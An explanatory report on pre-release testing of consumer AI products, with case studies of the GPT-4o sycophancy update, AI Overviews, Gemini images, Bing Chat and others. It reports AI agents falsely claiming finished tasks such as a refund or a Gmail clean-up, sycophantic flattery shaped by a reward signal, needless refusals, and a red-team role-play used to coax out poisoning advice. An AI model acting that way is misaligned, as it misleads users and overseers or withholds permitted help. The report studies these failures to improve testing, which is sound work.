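# Testing Consumer AI Products Before Release: Everyday Failures and Staged Review

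## How consumer AI products are tested, and what counts as an everyday failure

Consumer AI products are services such as chatbots, AI-written search answers and voice assistants that the public uses directly for questions and errands. Their developers run several kinds of test before each release, but the products still fail on ordinary requests, which are those made with no attempt to make the product misbehave. An everyday failure is a wrong, harmful or useless response to an ordinary request, including an errand left undone. The failure rate is the share of requests on which a given failure occurs. Even a low rate affects many people because these products are so widely used. ChatGPT alone served 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a figure in Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026).

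### A product is more than a model

Companies build each product around a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. Engineers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They may connect the model to web search, give it a memory of earlier conversations and let it operate tools, for instance to send an email or change a booking. They also add filters, choose default settings and design the screen or voice interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

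A product can therefore be faulty even when its model is sound. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, had become worse. Customers who called the same Claude models directly did not have this problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the screen appear frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant gradually lost the record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and the quality of the code fell.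 Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20.

Microsoft's testers similarly report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product. They add that testers who ignore the databases and filters around the model will probably miss weaknesses.

### The usual tests before launch

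Companies use different names for the steps, but the sequence is fairly standard, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists most of it for ChatGPT. It usually starts with offline evaluation, in which the company runs a fixed set of prompts through the new version and scores the answers before any user sees that version. The old version can answer the same prompts, so this is an easy way to find regressions, which are tasks the new version does worse than the old one or no longer does at all.

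The meaning of the score depends on where the prompts came from. Prompts drawn at random from real use let the company estimate how often users will meet a fault. Many prompt sets serve another purpose. OpenAI built some of its "Production Benchmarks" around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it states in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) also uses a deliberately difficult set. Scores from such sets are good for ranking versions of a model, but they don't show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

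Hands-on testing is less structured. People, usually staff, use the product freely before launch and report what seems wrong. They can notice a grating tone or odd behavior that nobody thought to write a test for. But there are few of them, and a colleague's unease is hard to weigh against good test scores. They may also be using a different version from the one customers will get. After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic decided to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

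Safety tests check for responses that could do serious harm, such as help with a weapon. Companies often set blocking criteria for these tests, which are results that stop a launch until someone resolves the problem. In red teaming, which accompanies these tests, people or programs try to make the product misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team has worked on over 100 products, stress that a red team can find new harms, while a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined. A red team can show that a bad response is possible, but it often cannot tell how likely that response is.

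In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a random share of its users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Google calls these "live" experiments in its search engine. Google says it ran over 700,000 experiments on Search in 2023 and launched 4,781 changes. A/B tests use real requests, which no earlier step can guarantee. However, the company typically records clicks, ratings and patterns of use, which can miss failures because users often do not complain.

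Potts and Sudhof took 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, after removing those labelled adversarial or explicit, and had an AI model mark the failures. It marked 63% of the conversations as failing in some way. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in only 12% was the failure plainly visible. There is some reason to be cautious about the 79%. Most of the conversations had a single user message, which left no turn in which to object, and the most common type of silent failure was a conversation that the user abruptly abandoned, perhaps after getting what they wanted. Among longer conversations, the silent share was 50%, so a company that relies on thumbs-down clicks would still miss many failures.

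The last step is a staged rollout, in which the company releases the product to growing groups of users and decides between groups whether to continue or stop. Rarer faults appear as the number of requests grows, and if things go badly the company can return users to the previous version, which is called a rollback. This process depends on someone telling real faults from noise. The three Claude Code changes affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

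### Adversarial and everyday failures

An adversarial failure is a bad response that someone deliberately set out to get. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot. If a parent asks how much fever syrup to give a three-year-old and the chatbot gives the dose for an eight-year-old, that is an everyday failure. An adversarial failure would be a visitor asking the chatbot to play a chemist in a crime novel and coaxing it, over twenty messages, into explaining how to poison someone without leaving a trace.

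The parent did nothing unusual and has no particular reason to doubt the dose, whereas the visitor had to work for the poisoning advice and knew what it was. Every parent who asks about the syrup may get the same wrong number until somebody notices. The poisoning advice appears only when someone tries to get it, though a trick that works can spread fast once posted online. It also mostly threatens third parties, while the wrong dose harms the family that trusted the product. A red team would look for the poisoning advice and might never ask about syrup, but a pharmacist with a list of routine dosage questions would find the syrup error in an afternoon.

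Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, yet they say most safety research assumes hostile intent. This focus on misuse predates today's chatbots. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that policy debate assumed AI products work, and so worried about misuse and neglected ordinary malfunction. They analyzed 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 and identified ten types of failure, one of which is adversarial attack.

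Researchers can measure how far attack prompts differ from normal use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two standard collections of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a word-based measure of similarity, the attack prompts scored 0.18 among themselves and 0.057 against the real queries. Without a reason to link the two, a clean result on such prompts does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Kaur notes that the prompts may still closely resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

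Innocent questions can also be very rare. Google (2008) reported that its search engine received many millions of entirely new queries every day. For example, someone might ask whether it matters that their tortoise ate part of a candle, and perhaps nobody will ever ask that again. This request is ordinary in its intent, and a bad answer to it is an everyday failure. But a fixed prompt set is unlikely to contain it, and even a large random sample will miss almost any particular rare question.

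The practical way to look for such faults is to borrow methods from red teaming. Bullwinkel's team plays harmless users as well as attackers. It has played a person in distress in long conversations with a chatbot. It has also given an image generator prompts about secretaries and bosses, 50 times each, without specifying anyone's gender, to see which genders it would depict.

A journalist who types odd questions into a search engine in the hope of a ridiculous answer is trying to produce a failure, but a curious child could type the same words. It seems best to count a failure as an everyday one if people would plausibly send the same request in good faith, whoever found it first. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends pairing red teaming with field testing, the study of a product in regular use, to learn whether a weakness that testers provoked also appears there.

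### The main everyday failures

The simplest everyday failure is a wrong fact. *EduWild* (2026), a catalogue of how classroom chatbots go wrong, gives the example of a student who asks for the derivative of x³. The bot answers 3x instead of 3x², then confirms the error when the student repeats it. Researchers often call fabricated statements hallucinations. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) attributes them to the way models produce likely text without grounding it in reliable evidence. Around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI measured accuracy on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. In its chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 9.6% of claims were incorrect for the standard model and 4.5% for the version that reasons at length before answering. At least one major error appeared in 11.6% and 4.8% of their responses,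 respectively. Newer models have since surpassed both.

In a misread-source failure, the product has the right evidence but gets the answer wrong. For example, a search answer might give last winter's opening hours from a page that also lists this summer's. The link beneath the answer makes it look well supported, so a grader has to open the page to find the error.

Products that act for their users can report an action that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks, on which models from eight families failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (36%), the assistant's last message claimed success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail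 tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may well explain the gap, but Advani cannot rule out other causes because only the telecom tasks allowed it.

The same fault occurs with personal errands. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested models under pressure, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query allowance during a Gmail clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that all eligible threads were gone. Users find this kind of fault hard to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about this and related failures, and participants thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. Developers have begun to look for the fault too. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores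 its models on false claims of completion, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours in its coding traffic.

A joke in reply to news of a death is a simple example of unsuitable tone. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It is harder to catch because many people enjoy it and may therefore rate a bad answer highly.

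A needless refusal happens when the product declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. If a safety test counts only harmful answers, needless refusals don't affect the score, and a company can improve it by making the product refuse more. Some test sets are designed to detect needless refusals; Kaur mentions XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that a product should answer.

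AI models can improve overall while getting worse in some ways. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. But the share of responses that gave users more than they asked for rose from 17.2% with the original models to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Four routes to the public

Everyday failures get past testing by four routes. The routes can overlap, and the Claude Code episode contains an example of each.

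1. Never tested. No test included the request or the condition that brings the failure out. The bug that erased old reasoning needed a session that had sat idle for over an hour. It passed code review, automated tests and use by staff, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions.

2. Tested but not measured. The failure occurs during testing, and no score registers it. Anthropic tried its cap on reply length for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran; a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Automatic grading can leave the same gap. Advani asked five AI models to pick out false successes from transcripts, and on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. The confident closing message misled them.

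3. Noticed but overruled. Someone sees a warning sign and the company launches anyway. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results at the lower reasoning setting, and it decided that the shorter waits were worth it. OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update in April 2025 although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Overruling a doubt need not be careless, since hardly any version is free of known flaws.

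4. Introduced after testing. The product that people use differs from the one that passed. Opus 4.6, one of the models in Claude Code, had been on release since February when Anthropic changed the settings around it in March. Sometimes the company changes nothing at all: a search product answers from web pages that other people edit, so an answer can go wrong overnight, with no launch at which anyone would have run a test.

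## What companies said they had missed: ChatGPT, Google Search, Gemini and Bing

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publicly explained what had gone wrong after four bad launches. Their explanations help show how everyday failures get past testing, because outsiders seldom learn which tests a company ran or what its staff thought of the results. Journalists later found early warnings about both ChatGPT and Bing that the companies had not mentioned.

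### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. In late April, OpenAI released an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

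The fault began in training. To prepare an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and other things, and the result depends on how much weight each signal carries.

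Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight and user ratings 10%, the frank answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither signal has changed its scores.

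Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

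Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that later examined the update blamed one factor, the heavy weight given to conversations that users had liked.

The combined model went through the usual tests before launch. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users who received the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying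 related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was a poor substitute. OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two answers users preferred, and it had just trained that version partly on thumbs-up ratings. A flattering model should do well on both measures. Good results could mean that ChatGPT had become more useful or better at pleasing people, and nobody could tell which from the numbers alone.

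OpenAI had tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also checked the model's answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. It used some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. So if a sincere user described a foolish plan and the model praised it, that response would not have failed any obvious test for blocking the launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same preoccupation with hostile users in safety research.

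Some hands-on testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI launched it despite these impressions. The company has since called this decision "the wrong call" and promised to let such doubts block a release. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's explanation, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

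Willison is probably right about this launch, but it is harder to say what rule OpenAI should have followed beforehand. Experienced testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not said how often that happened. Their unease was a strong signal if they objected to one update in ten, but a weak one if they objected to nearly all of them.

The timing of the release made things worse because everyone had the update two days before OpenAI recognized the fault. The company started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A staged rollout can limit harm only if the company waits between groups for at least as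 long as it takes to notice a problem.

After The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the paper that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions of the update on users. The standout was one that staff came to call HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests, but it did not say that a higher rate of return had counted in favour of this update.

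The article also describes the testers' doubts as more specific than OpenAI made them sound, which would make the decision to overrule them harder to defend. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, but OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it. Both statements could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test finding.

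The rollback also achieved less than OpenAI suggested. The company said it had returned users to a version with more balanced behaviour, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG from late March, was sycophantic as well. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

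Companies usually test a new version by comparing it with the one it replaces. If the old version is already sycophantic, the comparison shows only how much sycophancy has increased. OpenAI needed a test that measured sycophancy against a fixed standard. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The update reached the public by two of the four routes. The sycophancy was present during testing, but no score measured it. People also noticed it but were overruled.

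### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results in Google Search. In May 2024, Google announced it was bringing them to everyone in the United States. Within two weeks, people were sharing summaries that recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza.

Google says the feature works differently from a chatbot. Its language model works with the search rankings, and Google designed it to show only information that top web results support. The company says overviews therefore generally do not make things up, but go wrong when the system misreads the question or the web page, or when there is little good information available.

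The rocks answer is an example of the last problem. Google calls the question a "data void" because hardly anyone has written seriously about how many rocks a person should eat. But The Onion, a satirical newspaper, had published a joke article about it, which a geological software company republished on its website. When someone typed the question into Google, the overview linked to that site and presented the joke as advice. The answer, that geologists recommend "at least one small rock a day", came almost word for word from a 2021 headline, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*.

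The pizza answer had a different cause. When someone searched for help with cheese that would not stick to pizza, the overview suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. According to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, the source was an 11-year-old Reddit comment that recommended Elmer's school glue and promised "a little unique flavor". The system picked a bad source when plenty of sensible advice about pizza was available, so this was not a data void.

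Both answers were based on real web pages, so both will pass if a grader checks only whether the linked page supports the answer. The grader also has to ask whether the page is serious, as most people would as soon as they read either answer.

Google says it tested the feature extensively before launch, through red teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of search traffic. These are reasonable tests, but none was likely to turn up the rocks answer. Practically no one had asked that question before, so a sample of typical queries would almost certainly leave it out. Even if one query in a million had been about eating rocks, a random sample of 10,000 would have had only a 1% chance of including one. The trials on live traffic must have covered many more queries, but someone still had to find the bad answers, and Google does not say how it checked for them.

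The only test result the company reports is that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page. It gives no accuracy figure for either.

#### One violation in 7 million queries

Google does give a figure for content policy violations, which it found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared. Google defines a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so a plain factual mistake may not count. One overview stated that only 17 American presidents had been white, which is badly wrong but may not have broken any policy. If, for example, 5% of overviews contained a factual mistake, there would be 350,000 wrong answers among 7 million overviews, and Google could still truthfully report a single violation.

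The figure also doesn't show how likely a user was to see a violation. If "unique" means that Google counted each distinct query once, a bad answer to a question that a million people typed counts the same as one that a single person saw. Google does not say how it looked for violations. In the same passage it mentions monitoring feedback and external reports, and if it relied mainly on those, it would have missed any violations that nobody reported. Outsiders have since measured accuracy directly, most recently in a 2026 test.

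#### Rare, contrived and faked queries

Google also argued that the examples in circulation were misleading. It said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed overviews giving dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant. It said that some of the real overviews came from nonsensical searches that people had apparently made up to produce errors, and that the others were generally for uncommon queries.

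The point about fakes is fair. Even Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, which is very critical of the company, accepts that many of the most viral screenshots were not real. People also share absurd answers and ignore dull correct ones, so we cannot estimate how often overviews fail, even from a large collection of genuine screenshots.

The point about uncommon queries is weaker. Platformer agrees that some were strange, such as one about making spaghetti with gasoline. But it considers the questions about presidents and pizza cheese straightforward uses of a search engine, which Google had handled well before it added AI. Google supports its claim about the rocks question with search statistics but offers nothing similar for the pizza question. And a small child might well ask in good faith about eating rocks.

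Rare queries are also very common when taken together, as the new queries Google receives every day show. A feature that answers them will often face questions that no tester has seen, and good web pages are most likely to be scarce for these questions. Google could have prepared by testing categories of query, such as questions where the only detailed source is a joke.

Google's repairs suggest that this would have been possible. It made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire, and limits on user-written content that could offer misleading advice. These are broad categories, and The Onion and Reddit are both well-known websites. The repairs did not work immediately, though, and Fortune (2024) reported on June 12 that the glue answer was still a problem.

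The rocks answer seems to have reached the public by the first route, because questions like it were never tested. The pizza answer could have come by the first or the second, since the trial on live traffic may have included similar questions without anyone noticing the bad replies. The fourth route, in which the failure is introduced after testing, is less likely for both answers. Web pages do change, but the joke and the Reddit comment were both years old.

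### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Three months before the trouble with AI Overviews, Google had to pause its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. It had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and had apparently refused to make images of white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gives two causes for the feature's failures. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asked for football players, for example, would probably not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. Second, the model became much more cautious than Google intended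 and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

In both cases Google had overcorrected while trying to avoid known problems with earlier image generators. A test for a known problem can miss the opposite one. If a tester requests 50 pictures of a boss and counts how varied the people are, a generator that varies people in every picture, whatever the request, will get an excellent score. The tester would also need prompts that call for specific people, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a request that Gemini should follow.

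Raghavan does not describe any testing before the launch, so the route has to be inferred. Probably nobody tried enough historical prompts, which would be the first route. If staff did try them and saw the results, it would be the third. Raghavan also writes that the model became too cautious "over time". If that happened after Google had finished testing, the refusals came by the fourth route, but the phrase could also refer to the months of development.

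### Bing Chat's long conversations, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using OpenAI technology that included GPT-4. It began with a limited preview that had a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or declared strong feelings. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him.

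Microsoft responded in a series of blog posts. *The new Bing & Edge*, which covers the first week, reported that 71% of the ratings on AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. It also said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It thought most users would never see this.

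Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. More conversations than that were at risk, because the trouble could start at 15 questions. Even 1% is not negligible for a search engine, since it amounts to 10,000 of every million conversations.

When Microsoft raised the limit to six turns a few days later, it said that such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that these things "would be impossible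 to discover in the lab".

This is hard to accept, because any patient tester can hold a long conversation, and so can a program. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a suitable tool. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, an AI agent played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. The same agent could have chatted about holiday plans for 40 turns, although the description dates from April 2023 and Microsoft may have built parts of the tool after the launch. Microsoft also used red teams and non-adversarial testers before the preview, but says that it learned about the problem with very long chats during the preview.

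#### Warnings from India

Microsoft had also tested the chatbot outside the lab, starting in India in late 2020 with a chat feature code-named Sydney. On November 23, 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled those that Roose and others received. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points out that the complaint appeared a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The forum has since gone offline, and the thread survives only as an archived copy.

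The complaint does not seem to have reached anyone who could act on it. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that the customer service representative on the forum did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that the bot should be fixed completely or removed. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

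Roose (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, about a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran together to review new models before release. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft withdrew the denial and confirmed that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed it beforehand but approved it later. The NZ Herald reprinted the first edition of the article, which had only the denial. The New Yorker later reported that Altman had not told OpenAI's board of directors about the missed review. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi, quotes the researcher Jacob Hilton recalling that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

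OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft directly. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned of the risk of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch.

It is unclear whether the user in India was talking to the early GPT-4 or to an older model, so the complaint may concern a somewhat different product. It was still a reason to test long and irritable conversations before a wider release. By Microsoft's own account, Bing Chat's failures fit the first route, because the company never tested for them. The second route also applies, because the behaviour appeared in the Indian trial and the team missed it in its analysis. If the Journal's report is correct, the third route applies too.

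### How far to trust a company's own account

The companies differ in how much they disclosed. The table covers their own explanations and leaves out what journalists found.

| Launch | Tests before launch that the company described | Results it gave | Doubts before launch that it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Offline evaluations, hands-on testing, safety tests, A/B test | Mostly good, no scores | Some testers felt the behaviour was off |
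| AI Overviews | Red teaming, typical queries, a share of live traffic | Accuracy similar to featured snippets, no figure | None |
| Gemini images | None | None | None |
| Bing Chat | Red teaming, non-adversarial testing | None | None |

OpenAI's account is the most informative, and its central admission is believable because it is embarrassing. If OpenAI had kept quiet, no outsider would have known so soon about the reward signal or the testers' unease. Explanations that excuse the company deserve more suspicion. Microsoft's claim that only the public could have found the problem looked weaker after the Indian complaint surfaced, and Google's remark about uncommon queries does not fit the pizza question well.

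Apart from Google's figure for policy violations, none of the companies published a failure rate from before or after launch. They did report user approval. OpenAI cited its A/B test, Microsoft cited its 71% approval figure, and Google said that people with AI Overviews were more satisfied with their search results. All three products had serious faults at the time. Approval can be high despite such faults because it is averaged over many requests, most of which probably went well, and sycophancy may itself raise approval.

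The failures that companies explain publicly are also a biased sample. These four were all easy to photograph and funny or alarming enough to spread. An assistant that falsely reports a refund is much less likely to cause a public scandal, so its maker has less reason to write about it. We also rarely hear about launches that a company stopped because testing found a problem. We therefore can't infer from these four cases which route is the most common or how many failures testing prevents.

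## What leaks and product histories show about release decisions

Leaked test results can show what a company knew when it decided whether to launch. In 2025, journalists obtained such results from two companies. The Washington Post had released AI-generated podcasts that did badly in its own tests, and Apple had held back a new version of its voice assistant Siri. There seems to have been no similar leak about Google's Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on home speakers and displays. But Google has set a date for withdrawing Assistant, after which people who dislike Gemini for Home can't switch back.

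### The Washington Post's podcasts

On December 10, 2025, the Post announced Your Personal Podcast, a feature of its mobile app. Users picked topics, a length and AI hosts, and the app generated a spoken briefing from the paper's journalism. Four days later, the news site Semafor published parts of the Post's internal review. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that testers marked each script as publishable or not, and that between 68% and 84% failed in three rounds of testing.

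The Post wanted a full list of problems to examine, so it told testers to fail doubtful scripts "as a precaution". This is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates how common the serious ones are. A script with one mispronounced name may have been counted as a failure, just like a script with an invented quotation. Suppose testers failed 75 of 100 scripts, and 45 of those had only trivial or doubtful faults. The other 30 would still be far too many for a newspaper. Even if only one script in ten contained a serious error, a daily listener would have a 52% chance of hearing at least one such error in a week.

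The Post could have got a better figure by sorting the failed scripts by the seriousness of their faults, but no such result has leaked. The number of scripts and the order of the three results have not leaked either. The order matters because a fall in the failure rate from 84% to 68% would suggest that the tool was improving.

The review concluded that more small changes to the prompts were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product review team recommended a release anyway, proposing to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and to label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors.

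Washington Post staff found serious errors in the paper's AI-generated podcasts within 48 hours of their release. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) cites four people who described invented and misattributed quotations. The tool had also added commentary, such as presenting a source's opinion as the Post's own position. Karen Pensiero, the paper's head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted to withdraw the tool immediately.

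The plan to iterate did not fit the review's diagnosis very well. If small changes had stopped helping, the Post needed a larger one, such as a program that checks every quotation against the original article. It could also have chosen a less ambitious product. The New Yorker uses AI voices to read its stories aloud, and its editor told Semafor that readers have largely embraced them. An AI voice may mispronounce a name, but it is unlikely to invent a quotation because it only reads a finished article.

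The Post stood by the release. Its spokesperson described beta as a normal stage of development and said that products are launched only if they prove "successful for the customer", which would make the December release another test. The statement also appears in TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

Companies learn some things only from early users, but the Post already knew before release that most scripts failed. Success with customers is also a weak test of accuracy, since a listener may enjoy a briefing without noticing an invented quotation.

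The podcasts reached the public by the third route, in which someone notices the problem but is overruled. The case is clearer than GPT-4o's because the Post overruled formal test results, not just testers' impressions. The Post had a pass mark for each script but apparently none for the product as a whole, so even a failure rate of 84% did not stop the launch.

The leak came during a dispute between the newsroom and the product team, and whoever shared the review may have picked out the most damaging passages. Still, the Post defended the process in its statement without disputing the figures, so they are probably accurate.

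### Siri's delay and its return as a beta

Apple had faced a similar choice in March 2025 and decided to wait. In June 2024, it had previewed a Siri that could draw on a user's personal information, understand what was on the screen and do more inside apps. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) describes one of Apple's examples, in which a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch reservation and Siri found the details in Mail and Messages.

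Apple said publicly that delivering the more personalized Siri features would take "longer than we thought" (quoted in TidBITS, *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*, 2025). A week later, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Robby Walker, then the head of Siri, had said at an internal meeting that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Walker said that Apple wanted users to get something they could count on, and that competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse" (quoted in Willison, *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, 2025). In June, according to AppleInsider, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi publicly confirmed that the features worked internally but not well enough to ship.

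Willison reasonably considered such failure rates unacceptable in a consumer product. If failures are independent, someone who made five requests a day would see no failures on about 33% of days at the higher success rate and 13% at the lower one.

The kind of failure matters too. If Siri can't find a flight, the user loses a minute opening the Mail app, but a wrong arrival time can leave someone's mother waiting at the airport. The leaked figures don't separate these failures, and it is unclear which requests Apple tried, so it makes little sense to compare the figures with the Post's. Walker was also speaking to staff after an embarrassing delay, so he had a reason to present the delay as a sign of high standards.

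After Apple delayed the features, customers brought a class action for false advertising, and MacRumors reports that Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle it. Apple had advertised the features before they worked, and the delay would probably have cost far less if it had waited to advertise them until they passed its tests.

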